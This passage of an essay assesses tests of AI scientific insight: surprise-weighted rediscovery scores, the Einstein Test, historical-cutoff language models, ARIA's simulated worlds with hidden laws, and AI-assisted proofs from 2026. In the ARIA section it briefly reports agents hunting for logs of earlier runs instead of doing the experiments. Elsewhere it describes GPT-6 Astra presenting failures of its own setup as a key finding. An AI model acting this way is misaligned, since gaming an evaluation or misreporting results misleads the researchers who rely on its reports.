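Progress between models has also been uneven. From GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, accuracy on the multiple-choice questions rose from 53.0% to 79.2%, and the proposals' specificity score rose from 2.9 to 6.2. Alignment rose only from 2.2 to 3.3, and accuracy on the yes-or-no questions did not improve. Newer models could do better, since GPT-5.4 is nine months old. But on this evidence, a model that writes more detailed and scientific proposals is not necessarily much better at anticipating results.

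A low score would be little evidence about insight if forecasting results were too hard for anyone. To check, Wu, Lu and colleagues gave people the same background material as GPT-4o for 100 results in AI. The people answered 73.0% of the yes-or-no questions and 67.0% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 52.5% and 40.0% for GPT-4o. They took part after many of the results were public, and some may have half-remembered an answer even though they were told to skip any results they recognized. GPT-4o is also more than two years old, and GPT-5.4 would probably have beaten the people on the multiple-choice questions. There is no sign that it would have beaten them on the yes-or-no questions, since it scored slightly lower than GPT-4o on the full set of those.

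## Whether a test can reach discoveries that nobody expected

A plain hit rate gives a system the same credit for rediscovering a finding that everyone expected as for one that surprised the whole field. If insight means finding what visible trends did not suggest, the surprising finding should count for more. Testers can keep the rediscovery test and give more weight to improbable findings, or they can build the test around discoveries that overturned a field, such as relativity.

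### Weighting hits by surprise

Information theory has a standard measure of surprise, in units called bits:

surprise = −log₂ p

Here p is the probability a baseline assigned to the finding before anyone published it. A finding with p = 0.5 is worth 1 bit, and halving p adds another bit. A finding with p = 0.01 is worth 6.6 bits.

Scoring each hit in bits, by how improbable the finding was, changes the comparison between generators A and B. Each made ten proposals, and A had six hits while B had one. If A's six findings each had a probability of 0.5 and B's had a probability of 0.01, A scores 6 bits and B scores 6.6.

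B's lead grows once we subtract the score expected from luck. Suppose each of A's proposals had a probability of 0.5 and each of B's had 0.01. Ten proposals like A's would produce five hits on average, worth 5 bits, so A scores only 1 bit above luck. Ten like B's would produce 0.1 hits on average, worth about 0.7 bits, so B scores about 6 bits above luck. B's result could still be a fluke, because ten independent guesses at 0.01 have a 9.6% chance of at least one hit. B's five good ideas that nobody pursued still receive no credit.

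Surprise weighting also gives vague proposals little credit. Some paper will almost certainly match "use feedback to make language models more reliable", so p is close to 1 and the match counts for almost nothing. The weighting would help "alien" hypotheses, which rarely match, because each match would count for more.

Many ordinary hits can still outweigh a few remarkable ones, however, because surprise grows only with the logarithm of improbability. When Artiles and colleagues gave moderate weight to avoiding existing authors, they gained 11 hits on new combinations of ideas and lost 320 hits on repeated ones. About one in 800 of the possible combinations appeared for the first time in 2025, so each new one is worth roughly 9.7 bits and the gain comes to about 106 bits. The loss is larger unless a repeat is worth less than a third of a bit, which would require the baseline to assign each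 one a probability of almost 80%.

### Where the probabilities come from

The result is only as reliable as the baseline's probabilities. For example, each of ForeSCITE's hits on new pairs of biomedical terms scores 16.7 bits against a baseline that picks pairs at random, but 7.2 bits against one that favors terms that already have many connections.

The baseline therefore has to be calibrated, meaning that findings it gives a 1% probability should turn up about 1% of the time. Testers can check this for ordinary findings. Among 1,000 forecasts at 1%, about ten should come true. To check forecasts of one in 10,000 equally well, they would need about 100,000 of them. No such set of forecasts exists for scientific revolutions, and nobody can say whether general relativity had a probability of one in a thousand or one in a billion.

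A language model can put a probability on any sentence, so a historical-cutoff model, one trained only on text from before a chosen date, looks like a ready-made baseline. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, use this idea to check whether such models really stop at their cutoff dates. They give the model a short description of a historical event and compute

bits per byte = −log₂ P(description) / length of the description in bytes

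where P is the probability the model gives to that exact wording. Historical-cutoff models showed more surprise at events after their cutoffs, while a modern model's surprise stayed comparatively flat across the centuries.

But much of this surprise comes from the wording rather than the event. At 1.5 bits per byte, a 100-byte description carries 150 bits, and most of those would remain even if the event were entirely predictable, because it could be described in countless ways. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which describes a classical Chinese model with a cutoff of 1840, also reports that surprise rises with the date of the test text even for models whose training text does not end in 1840, and that the size of the rise depends on which training and test texts are paired. A raw surprise score therefore cannot serve as p. Testers could instead compare a true claim with a false one in nearly the same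 words, but the earlier test of altered findings suggests that language models are poor at telling such claims apart.

Even with perfect probabilities, the score would measure surprise, not importance. Suppose a study of 1,000 genes finds that one is slightly more active in tired mice. If every gene was equally likely, naming the right one in advance would score about 10 bits, more than B's hit, though the result might matter to nobody. The detection of the Higgs boson in 2012 was one of the most important physics results in decades, but predicting it would score few bits because most physicists expected it.

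Surprise and importance tend to go together. Feng Shi and James Evans showed this in *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts* (2023), which covers tens of millions of papers and patents. They built a model that predicts which keywords will appear together in a paper and which journals it will cite, and they counted papers with less probable combinations as more surprising. Surprising work was more likely to reach the top 10% by citations, and it most often came from researchers who took a result to an audience in a distant field.

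This is good evidence that a computer can measure surprise at scale without asking anyone's opinion. It does not show that a surprising proposal is likely to be good, because most strange combinations that failed never became papers or patents, so the study does not include them. A measure based on keywords and journals can also miss a surprise that uses familiar terms. For example, it could miss the discovery that cf-PICIs pick up phage tails outside the cell, because the same group's 2023 paper had already used those terms together.

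### The Einstein Test

Another approach is to choose discoveries whose importance and surprise nobody doubts. Five researchers proposed one in May 2026 under the name of the Einstein Test. It has five steps:

1. The developers give a testing team their system's design and training procedure.
2. A committee of experts chooses a past breakthrough without telling the developers which one. It collects what people knew before the breakthrough and removes everything later. The system may train on this collection and on nothing else.
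3. The testing team tells the system which problems troubled scientists at the time.
4. Another team of experts acts as a research assistant. If the system asks for an experiment that was possible in the period, the team supplies the data. If it was not possible, the system may design a different one, and the team has it carried out.
5. The system works until it announces a solution, insists on a wrong one or gives up. It passes if its answer is formally equivalent to the historical discovery or goes beyond it.

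The fourth step improves on most rediscovery tests because it lets the agent ask for an experiment. The agent in the answerability case could not run the experiment that would have corrected its proposal.

The designers expect success on past breakthroughs to indicate potential for new ones, because they take the past to be the best predictor of the future. They also describe a second version, in which a system that has passed the first gets all of today's knowledge and a field in which to find something new.

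The inference is sensible, but the past cases are easier because the committee knows that the problem has a solution and that somebody reached it from roughly the material in the collection. A researcher today may spend years finding out whether a puzzle calls for a new theory or comes from a faulty instrument. The designers also do not say how many breakthroughs a system must reproduce to pass, and one success out of twenty would be much weaker evidence than one out of one.

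The third step is the most likely to give the answer away. The designers warn against guidance that highlights facts whose importance became clear only later. Yet one of their examples, for special relativity, is to challenge the system to explain time dilation, the effect by which moving clocks run slow. Einstein himself introduced that concept to explain what his theory meant. The question would give the system the idea that time depends on motion, which is most of what was surprising about the theory.

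Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a single-case version of the test at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. He would train a language model on knowledge up to 1911 and see whether it could find general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, reports that Hassabis regards this as a test of general AI.

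A training cutoff of 1911 is too late for Hassabis's test to show whether a machine could have Einstein's central idea, that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable. Einstein had the idea in 1907 and published it in a review article soon afterwards, so the model could have read it. The test would still cover the very hard mathematical work of turning the idea into a theory, which took Einstein several more years.

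### What historical-cutoff models have done

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, has tried something close to the harder test. In a project called Machina Mirabilis, he trained a model with 3.3 billion parameters on text from before 1900 to see whether it could produce quantum mechanics and both theories of relativity. He described observations to it, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. According to Zhang, the model once answered that light breaks up into many independent pulses. That is close to Einstein's 1905 proposal that light comes in separate packets of energy, or quanta. The model failed on most attempts, writing plausible physics in the style of its sources but showing no grasp of how the phenomena were related.

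The pulses are less impressive than they sound, because Hla chose which observation to put in the prompt. Physicists in 1900 knew of many odd observations, few of which led to a new theory, and he picked one that did. For relativity he also supplied Einstein's elevator thought experiment, in which a person in a closed, accelerating box feels what seems to be gravity. A model that concludes from this that gravity and acceleration are alike has completed Einstein's argument without having to come up with the thought experiment.

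Surprise weighting could account for such hints by giving the baseline the same prompt. Suppose a trend-following baseline would propose a given idea once in 1,000 tries without the hint and once in ten tries with it. The idea then scores 3.3 bits instead of 10, and the person who wrote the prompt gets credit for the other 6.7.

An answer can also reach the model through later text that leaks into its training data. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) present a model with 13 billion parameters, trained on English text from before 1931. They filtered the text for anachronisms, but Talkie can still name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936, list laws he signed, and give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Such leaks can come from wrong dates in library catalogues and from modern introductions and footnotes in old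 books. The newest software for reading scanned pages also sometimes inserts modern facts into the text.

Teaching the model to hold a conversation introduces more modern influence. Levine and colleagues used one modern language model to grade Talkie's answers and another to generate practice conversations with it, and they acknowledge that this shapes its behaviour. Luo and colleagues took more care with TypewriterLM, their 7.2-billion-parameter model with a cutoff of 1913. They restricted the answers it was trained on to words from a historical source passage, plus a short list of function words such as "the".

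Levine and colleagues suggest three discoveries as targets for Talkie: Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers, Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent and Chester Carlson's 1942 patent for xerography, the process behind the photocopier. They have not reported results for any of the three. A success would need careful checking, since a model trained on text about the United Nations may also have been trained on text about computers.

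Levine and colleagues tested whether Talkie, a model with no knowledge of digital computers, could learn to program from a few examples. Given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, Talkie wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. They think this suggests some understanding of inverse functions, but every correct program was either one simple line or a small change to an example.

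An easier approach would be to tell a modern model to ignore everything after a certain date. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) point out in *Time Machine Experiments* that this does not work reliably, because later knowledge still affects the answers. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues try to stop models from relying on memory by restating landmark discoveries as puzzles without their fields' technical terms. That makes an answer harder to recognise, but whoever writes the puzzle has already isolated the problem, which is often the hard part.

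### Why a small model's failure says little

Luo and colleagues gave several historical-cutoff models two sets of school science questions, one easier and one harder. Hla's model appears in their results as GPT-1900. Most of the questions offer four answers, so guessing would score about 25%.

| Model | Training text | Parameters | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | To 1900 | 3.3 billion | 36.7% | 23.9% |
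| TypewriterLM | 1700–1913 | 7.2 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% |
| Talkie | To 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | To 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% |

On the harder questions, the model that failed to discover relativity did no better than guessing. Some of these questions are unfair to it because they assume knowledge that nobody had in 1900. Levine and colleagues compared Talkie with a model of the same design trained on the modern web, and found that removing anachronistic questions roughly halved the gap between them. Even so, we wouldn't expect a student with these scores to make a discovery in theoretical physics. A model this weak would very likely fail whether or not language models can make such discoveries in principle, so its failure tells us almost nothing about larger models.

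The training text is also poor material for the task. Luo and colleagues' collection contains 54 billion tokens (words and pieces of words). Scientific papers from the Royal Society make up 0.13% of it, although some of the books are scientific too. Scanning errors spoil much of the rest. In one experiment, models trained on uncorrected scans learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions. All three historical models in the table learned from English text, while Planck, Mach and Einstein wrote mainly in German, as did Riemann, whose geometry underlies general relativity.

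Larger models would make a fairer test. Levine and colleagues planned to release one comparable to GPT-3 in the summer of 2026, and they estimate they could collect over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. In September, though, Yakura and colleagues still listed Talkie among the largest models of this kind. The limited amount of text that survives from before 1911 also restricts how capable these models can become, and even the original ChatGPT was far weaker than the models that now do research. If a historical-cutoff model of that size failed too, it would be hard to say whether it lacked insight or was trained on too little text.

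### Whether relativity needed a leap

Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind argues in *LLMs can't jump* (2026) that today's language models could not have invented general relativity, however much computing power they had. He distinguishes three kinds of reasoning. Induction finds a general rule in many examples, deduction works out what follows from a rule, and abduction invents an explanation for something puzzling and may need only one example.

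He then rules out induction and deduction as the source of the theory. Induction needs data that the old theory gets wrong, and in 1907 there was hardly any. Newton's theory treats the mass that resists a push as equal to the mass that gravity pulls on, and experiments had confirmed this to about one part in a billion. The one known anomaly was a slight drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an undiscovered planet they called Vulcan. A system trained to reduce its prediction errors would have had almost none to reduce. Deduction cannot supply the theory's starting assumptions because it has to begin from them.

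The remaining form of reasoning is abduction, as when Einstein imagined a man falling from a roof and realised that the man would feel no gravity. Zahavy calls this a jump from experience to a new principle, and he thinks it depended on a physical sense of what falling is like. Language models have only text, so Zahavy proposes giving AI systems simulated worlds in which they can act and observe the results.

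Zahavy concedes that an AI system could plausibly notice the conflict between Newton's instantaneous gravity and Maxwell's theory of electromagnetic fields, and derive general relativity from Einstein's assumptions. He thinks it might even have corrected the mistake that delayed Einstein and his collaborator Marcel Grossmann by two years, when they found nearly the right equations in 1913 but wrongly rejected them. On this account, Hassabis's 1911 test mostly measures abilities that Zahavy already expects AI to have.

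The weak point in Zahavy's argument is the claim that the data held no clue. The equality of inertial and gravitational mass was an error-free prediction, but it was also an unexplained coincidence, and Einstein said that his idea gave this peculiar law a deep physical meaning. A system that searched for unexplained coincidences, and not only for errors, might have noticed it. Zahavy's claim that language models are incapable of the jump also rests on reasoning about how they work and on one historical case, without an experiment. The physical experience he considers essential is familiar to anyone who has fallen, so it can't have been what set Einstein apart.

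One experiment does support his worry about induction. Zhang reports that Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues trained a model on the orbits of simulated planets that all obeyed Newton's law. The model could predict orbits without having found that law. When the researchers looked for the law of gravity it had learned, they found a different wrong one for each planetary system. But this was a specialised model of orbits, not a language model that could read and reason about physics.

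*LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) extends the argument to Max Planck, who in 1900 proposed that energy comes in fixed amounts. Planck is a weaker case for Zahavy's side because he had a clear error signal, which was missing for gravity. Classical physics predicted that a hot object should radiate unlimited energy at short wavelengths, which was plainly false. This showed that a new explanation was needed, though Planck still had to choose a strange one.

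*The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) says the supposed limit is still debated, now that experiments have confirmed some predictions from systems such as Co-Scientist. Those confirmations show that AI systems can propose new explanations for particular facts, but they do not settle the dispute over general relativity, because explaining how cf-PICIs reach new bacteria required no change to the principles of biology.

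### A gap in the record of AI discoveries

Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, based on the record of AI in physics up to July 2026. They sort discoveries into three loose categories. Category A contains new solutions, predictions and devices, Category B contains new equations and laws, and Category C contains new principles and mathematical frameworks, such as calculus. They list AI discoveries in Categories A and B, but put only a question mark in Category C.

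They do not attribute this to a lack of creativity, and they cite results in mathematics where AI systems made choices that surprised the experts. "Novelty is cheap in a sufficiently large search space," they write. The scarce skill is estimating which strange idea will be worth the effort and sticking with it, as Einstein did with relativity for about a decade. Language models mostly learn to produce output that is consistent with their training text and acceptable to human raters, but an idea that overturns a field looks wrong to people in that field at first.

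If Shalyt and colleagues are right, the training that helps a model in an ordinary rediscovery test could hurt it in an Einstein Test. A model that leans towards the consensus will predict next year's papers well, because most papers stay within the consensus. A high score on the rediscovery test would then be no reason to expect success on the Einstein Test. But the researchers' account of the missing skill is partly a guess because, as they admit, physicists rarely write down how they choose problems.

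The record has changed since July. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that in November AI systems helped produce a candidate framework for quantizing gravity and a proposed lattice definition of the Standard Model of particle physics. Shalyt and colleagues had warned that AI might struggle to ever offer a serious contender for a theory of quantum gravity. The new framework fills the gap in Category C only if it describes nature, because they count only the successful use of a new principle. Physicists have found quantum gravity very hard to test.

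An empty category would not prove much about AI, because human physicists have not produced another general relativity in the past few decades either. Shalyt and colleagues suggest using rediscovery as a control. If AI systems could find old theories with the answers withheld, but still found no new ones, the reason might be that the remaining theories are too complex or too hard to test.

### The people close behind Einstein

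The argument for a unique leap looks weaker once we include Einstein's rivals, two of whom appear in Zahavy's own account. Henri Poincaré had worked with the equations that relate time for a moving observer to time for one at rest. For an observer moving at speed v, the time of an event at position x and time t is

t′ = (t − vx/c²) / √(1 − v²/c²)

where c is the speed of light. Poincaré treated t′ as a "fictitious time", a useful device in the calculation. Einstein's step in 1905 was to say that t′ is simply what the moving observer's clock reads.

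This is a problem for the Einstein Test, which passes any answer formally equivalent to the historical discovery. A system that wrote down the right equations but called t′ fictitious might pass, although it would have reached only what was already in print. If the committee also required Einstein's interpretation, it would have to judge an explanation in words, and the test would lose the clear pass or fail that makes it attractive.

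In November 1915, David Hilbert, one of the leading mathematicians of the time, was racing Einstein to the equations of general relativity. Einstein submitted a paper every week for four weeks and presented the final equations on 25 November. As the counts of multiple discovery would suggest, a problem recognised as important had attracted a second capable person. But Hilbert joined the race after Einstein had spent years working out what the theory had to achieve. His part in it is good evidence that others could have taken the last step, but not that anyone else was about to have Einstein's idea of 1907.

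So the theory developed in several steps, and a fair score would value each one separately. Measuring surprise in bits makes this easy, because the surprise of a chain of steps is the sum of the surprises of each step given the ones before. Suppose, for illustration, that a baseline gave the principle of 1907 a chance of one in 1,000, and gave the final equations a chance of one in ten once the principle was known. The whole theory would be worth 13.3 bits, 10 of them for the principle. A model with a 1911 cutoff could earn only the 3.3 bits for the equations, because the principle was already known by then. Hla's prompt included the elevator, which revealed much of the principle, so a model given that prompt should earn much less than the full 10 bits for it.

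### Simulated worlds with hidden laws

All tests on past science have two problems: the answer is already in print, and the tester knows it. ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) describes a way around the first problem. ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, built five simulated worlds for chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and cause and effect. Each world has about five hidden rules that differ completely from those on Earth. No literature describes these rules, so neither recall nor extrapolating research trends can help.

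Albert, the system that explores these worlds, consists of several agents built on the same language model. One makes a first round of observations with the three to six instruments available. Another proposes hypotheses, some safe and some risky, along with experiments to test them. A third chooses the most useful experiment and a fourth carries it out. They repeat this for up to 24 hours, stopping early if the agent in charge decides that it has the full theory. Other language models then count how many rules the theory gets right.

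The results varied widely between worlds. GPT-5.5 found all five rules in the chemistry world, and Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. In the world of cause and effect, Gemini 3.5 Flash found every relationship and GPT-5.5 missed one. Neither found more than three of the five rules in ecology, genetics or physics, and some of those rules were missed by every model that ARIA tried. Total scores rose considerably over the six months before June 2026, and more capable models have come out since.

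ARIA's scoring is generous. Each model explored each world three times and only its best run counted, so a model that found one, two and four rules in its three runs would get credit for four. Wrong rules were not penalized, so a theory with five correct rules and ten false ones would get full marks, even though it would be of little use to a scientist. But partly correct rules got no credit, and people checked many of the verdicts. ARIA also had to isolate the runs from one another, because in early trials some agents looked for the logs of previous attempts instead of doing the experiments.

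These worlds give better evidence against the pure trend-following account than any match with a later paper, because there is no trend to follow. Extrapolating from a literature can't explain how a model works out five unfamiliar laws of chemistry from its own experiments. It is harder to judge how unfamiliar the laws are, because ARIA keeps them secret so that they don't end up in training data. ARIA also raises the possibility that worlds designed with the help of language models suit those models.

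The designers also knew the laws when they chose the instruments, so each instrument is a hint that the quantity it measures matters. Every phenomenon in these worlds can be observed, and the system can keep experimenting for hours, which favors induction. Einstein had almost the opposite problem, because the existing theory already fitted nearly every measurement and there was no obvious reason to replace it. A simulated world could reproduce that situation by giving the system a successful but false theory at the start and letting it decide whether the theory needs replacing.

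## What AI systems produce when they are not scored against the literature

We can judge the originality of AI systems more directly by looking at what they produce when there is no later paper to match. Rediscovery scores understate their insight if these ideas are more original than their hits suggest, and overstate it if the ideas are mostly conventional. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. When people ask AI systems for research ideas, they mostly get familiar ones, but the same kind of system has solved famous mathematical problems by methods that surprised the experts.

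### Ideas for scientists' own problems

The largest study of AI research ideas had scientists judge ideas about problems they had worked on. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, took 121,640 recent preprints, mostly in biology and medicine, and used a language model to separate the puzzle each paper addressed from its authors' hypotheses. They gave 26 language models only the puzzle and its background, asked for hypotheses, and invited the papers' authors to rate five of them. The 6,749 who took part rated each hypothesis for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true, and their own willingness to adopt it.

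Nineteen of the models answered without first reasoning through the problem, and their hypotheses for any one paper were strikingly similar. The five reasoning models produced more varied hypotheses, but Bao and colleagues could not firmly conclude whether these were more or less varied than the scientists'. The finding of similarity therefore applies mainly to an older type of model.

Scientists rarely propose null hypotheses, which state that something has no effect or that two things are unrelated. Every model proposed them even less often, including two research agents that could search the web. Bao and colleagues suggest that the models' training data contains few null results because scientists seldom publish them. A good null hypothesis also requires knowing what a field expects, because the absence of an effect is interesting only if people believed in the effect. The agent in the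 answerability case showed a similar weakness when it repeated an encouraging result that did not hold up.

Bao and colleagues also measured how similar each AI hypothesis was to the surveyed authors' own, which shows how scientists rate ideas that come close to being hits. For each 0.1 increase in similarity (where 1 is a perfect match), ratings on a nine-point scale were about 0.34 points higher for probability and 0.23 higher for feasibility, but 0.32 lower for novelty. Authors were also more willing to adopt similar ideas than these ratings would predict. Bao and colleagues treat this as a bias, though authors who have tested a hypothesis also have good reason to believe ideas that resemble it. Either way, the best-informed judges found the ideas that would do best in a rediscovery test the most believable and the least new.

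Language models cannot easily replace these judges. Bao and colleagues tested whether existing automated methods could predict which of two hypotheses a scientist had found more novel, using 5,000 pairs, each rated by a single scientist. None of the methods did much better than chance. A model they trained on the scientists' ratings was right 69% of the time in biology and 64% in the social sciences.

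### Careful research with few new concepts

Asking a system for a hypothesis in one attempt is a narrow test, and the system might have better ideas while doing research. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier 2026) describes a twelve-week experiment by Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall and colleagues in which 35 human laboratories ran 936 agents, about two-thirds of them on Claude models. People chose the topics and provided hardware and budgets. The agents did the research, mostly experiments on small language models, and wrote 936 studies.

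Two Gemini models compared 202 of these studies with human preprints from the same months, with authorship hidden. On a ten-point scale, the agents' studies scored about two points higher for rigor and for matching claims to evidence, but 0.39 points lower for novelty. The novelty gap is weak evidence that the agents lack originality, because it is small and Bao and colleagues found that language models judge novelty poorly.

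A closer comparison found a much larger gap. Ahmad and colleagues compared 125 agent studies on continual learning, teaching a model new things without making it forget old ones, with 166 human papers from leading conferences. Of the human papers, 90% introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem setting, compared with 20% of the agent studies. Among the human papers, 76% proposed a fix that beat the strongest existing method, compared with 11% of the agent studies. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) sums up the experiment as more rigorous research with far fewer novel concepts.

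This comparison favors the humans, because leading conferences reject most submissions and their reviewers look for novelty, while the agent studies had not been screened this way. But selection can't easily explain another difference that Maier reports. When agents and humans had asked the same question, only the humans turned the answer into a method or benchmark that the rest of the field could use. Most of the agents only diagnosed a problem in a testbed they had built. In controlled trials, agents that could see one another's scores also converged on an early leader instead of exploring.

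The agents readily reported negative results. Only 22.6% of the studies reported support for their main hypothesis, so the shortage of null hypotheses in the survey may apply more to proposing ideas than to reporting results. The agents were less good at interpreting their findings. In 68% of the 552 abstracts with null results, they treated the failure to find an effect as proof that there was none.

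The most capable models have some of the same weaknesses. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two models and four others on tasks from everyday work at Epoch AI, a group that studies AI progress. On every task, all six models fell short of the standard Epoch expects of its employees. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings.

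In an earlier round, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*) found that models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into runnable experiments. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment, it gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Some of the 936 agents made a similar mistake, plotting thousands of errors from an overloaded service as a "collapse" of self-improvement. Both mistakes had more to do with interpreting results than with coming up with ideas. But unexpected results often lead to new ideas, and a system that can't distinguish them from the effects of a broken setup will struggle to use them.

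### A new code for an old conjecture

The evidence for originality is much stronger in mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of results that its models found, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot posed in 2002.

The conjecture concerns puzzles in which each variable takes one of k values and each rule links two variables, so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. With k = 7, for example, a rule might say that x − y must leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7. If every rule can be satisfied at once, you can easily find a solution by choosing a value for one variable, following the rules to the others, and trying another value if that fails. The conjecture says the puzzles become very hard once a few rules must be broken. For a large enough k, telling puzzles where 99% of the rules can hold at once from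 those where at most 1% can is at least as hard as any problem whose solutions are easy to check. The proof implies that, for many optimization problems, even slightly beating the standard approximations is just as hard.

Proofs of this kind usually translate a problem already known to be hard into a new one. The translation replaces each value with a codeword, a string of bits, and adds a test that checks whether the string encodes a single value by reading only a few of its bits. The traditional choice is the long code, which represents the value i by listing the i-th bit of every possible string of k bits. With k = 3, the strings run from 000 to 111, and the codeword for the value 2 is the list of their middle bits, 00110011.

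A noise test helps to tell a real codeword from a false one. The tester picks a random k-bit string x and flips each of its bits with a small probability ε to get a second string, y. The codeword passes if it has the same entry for x and y. Each entry in a real codeword depends on only one bit of the string, so

P(real codeword passes) = 1 − ε

Now take a list that records whether most of the k bits are 1. This list does not encode any single value, and when k is large,

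P(majority list passes) ≈ 1 − arccos(1 − 2ε)/π

With ε = 0.01, the real codeword passes 99% of the time and the majority list passes about 93.6% of the time. Hardness proofs use gaps like this one.

The long code has 2^k bits, which is often too many, and researchers had developed a more compact alternative called the short code. OpenAI's system used neither. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had spent years trying to prove the conjecture, read the proof on the night of its release. In *The Mathocalypse*, her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), quotes her as writing that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test" and uses "some crazy recursive construction", meaning one built from smaller versions of itself.

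Moshkovitz knows the existing codes well, so her opinion that this one is new is worth taking seriously. But it was a first impression, and she found the paper impossible to read without AI help. She also thinks there may be a proof that uses a more natural code, which would make the new code less necessary but wouldn't affect its originality. The new code does well on both parts of the adapted version of Simonton's formula, because it settled a major problem and someone following the field's trends would probably have proposed a variation on a familiar code instead.

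Another result in the same release settled a question from 2007. Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg had asked whether a quantum computer could efficiently carry out any operation on its qubits if it could look up answers in a suitable table of ordinary bits. OpenAI's models proved that it can, which Aaronson describes as the opposite of what most researchers expected. The models were evidently not limited to confirming the consensus. But the result does not show that they predicted the answer, because a system can try to prove both a statement and its opposite and keep whichever proof works.

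### The Riemann hypothesis and its rivals

On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains that under the hypothesis, the number of primes up to n stays about as close to its expected value as it would if each number x had an independent 1/ln x chance of being prime.

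Alpöge and Claude adapted a method that the mathematician Sergei Stepanov had used on a simpler version of the hypothesis, in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Stepanov's method uses a function that equals zero many times over at the points being counted, which limits how many there can be. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of these repeated zeros. Alpöge guided the work towards a setting where a known construction, the theta lift, could imitate one repetition. He credits Claude with the startling suggestion of chaining about √X of these lifts to deal with primes up to X.

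The proof therefore extends an old method with known tools, but that does not make it an obvious next step. Stepanov's method is more than half a century old, and the hypothesis had attracted many of the world's best mathematicians. People also often build proofs from known ideas. The computer scientist Bill Gasarch (2026) makes this point ironically in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, where he says that AI merely combines known ideas, unlike most mathematicians, who come up with new ones.

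It is too early to say how much new mathematics the proof contains. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran all 17 million lines through two independent proof checkers, which found no errors. His 265-page guide for human readers still assumes thirteen statements without proof. Torres (2026), in *No. 036*, describes a joint effort by mathematicians to extract a proof that people can follow. The mathematician Terence Tao had said in an interview, quoted by Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, that a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Alpöge's description so far sounds more like a new connection.

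Mathematicians had long assumed that the hypothesis was true, so any originality in the proof lies in its method. Predicting the conclusion would have earned almost no credit on a scale that rewards surprise, and a rediscovery test that matched only conclusions would miss everything interesting about the proof. The timing did surprise people. Williams reports that skilled forecasters had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another of the Millennium problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis, by the end of 2026.

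There is also some evidence that people were close to the same results. Alessandro Masullo had privately shared a 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis, written without AI, months before Alpöge's announcement. If his proof holds up, proving the hypothesis will be a multiple discovery, made by one person working alone and another working with AI. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that three computer scientists rushed to publish their own milestone result after hearing rumors of OpenAI's proof.

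AI systems have now produced a multiple discovery among themselves. In the late 1970s, the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured that computing the permanent, a relative of the determinant in which every term has a plus sign, takes a number of steps that grows faster than any fixed power of n, the size of the matrix. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs on the same day, 23 November. The minimum number of steps in each proof is

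Anthropic: exp(c (log n)^(4/3))

OpenAI: exp(c (log n)^(5/4))

where c is some positive constant, which may differ between the two. Any fixed power n^a equals exp(a log n), so both bounds eventually exceed it. The different exponents suggest that the companies did not find the same proof.

The companies may have timed their releases with each other in mind, so the shared date is less of a coincidence than it looks. But if two systems proved the theorem at around the same time, it had probably become a next step for systems of that ability, although people had failed to prove it for over 40 years. The adjacent possible therefore depends on who is searching, because a system that knows every branch of mathematics can be one step away from an idea that a specialist in one branch would need many steps to reach.

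### Original methods and original questions

All of these problems came from people.

| Problem | Who posed it | When AI solved it |
|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | Bernhard Riemann, 1859 | November 2026 |
| Valiant's conjecture on the permanent | Leslie Valiant, late 1970s | November 2026 |
| Unique Games Conjecture | Subhash Khot, 2002 | October 2026 |
| Unitary synthesis (the lookup-table problem) | Scott Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg, 2007 | October 2026 |
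| Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture | Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis, 2009 | November 2026 |

Aaronson (2026) explains in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that the last of these rules out a class of large quantum speedups on random inputs. He and Ambainis had already worked out what would follow if the conjecture were true, so its importance was known before the AI system worked on it. In each case, people had decided what was worth knowing, and the AI system had to work out how to establish it.

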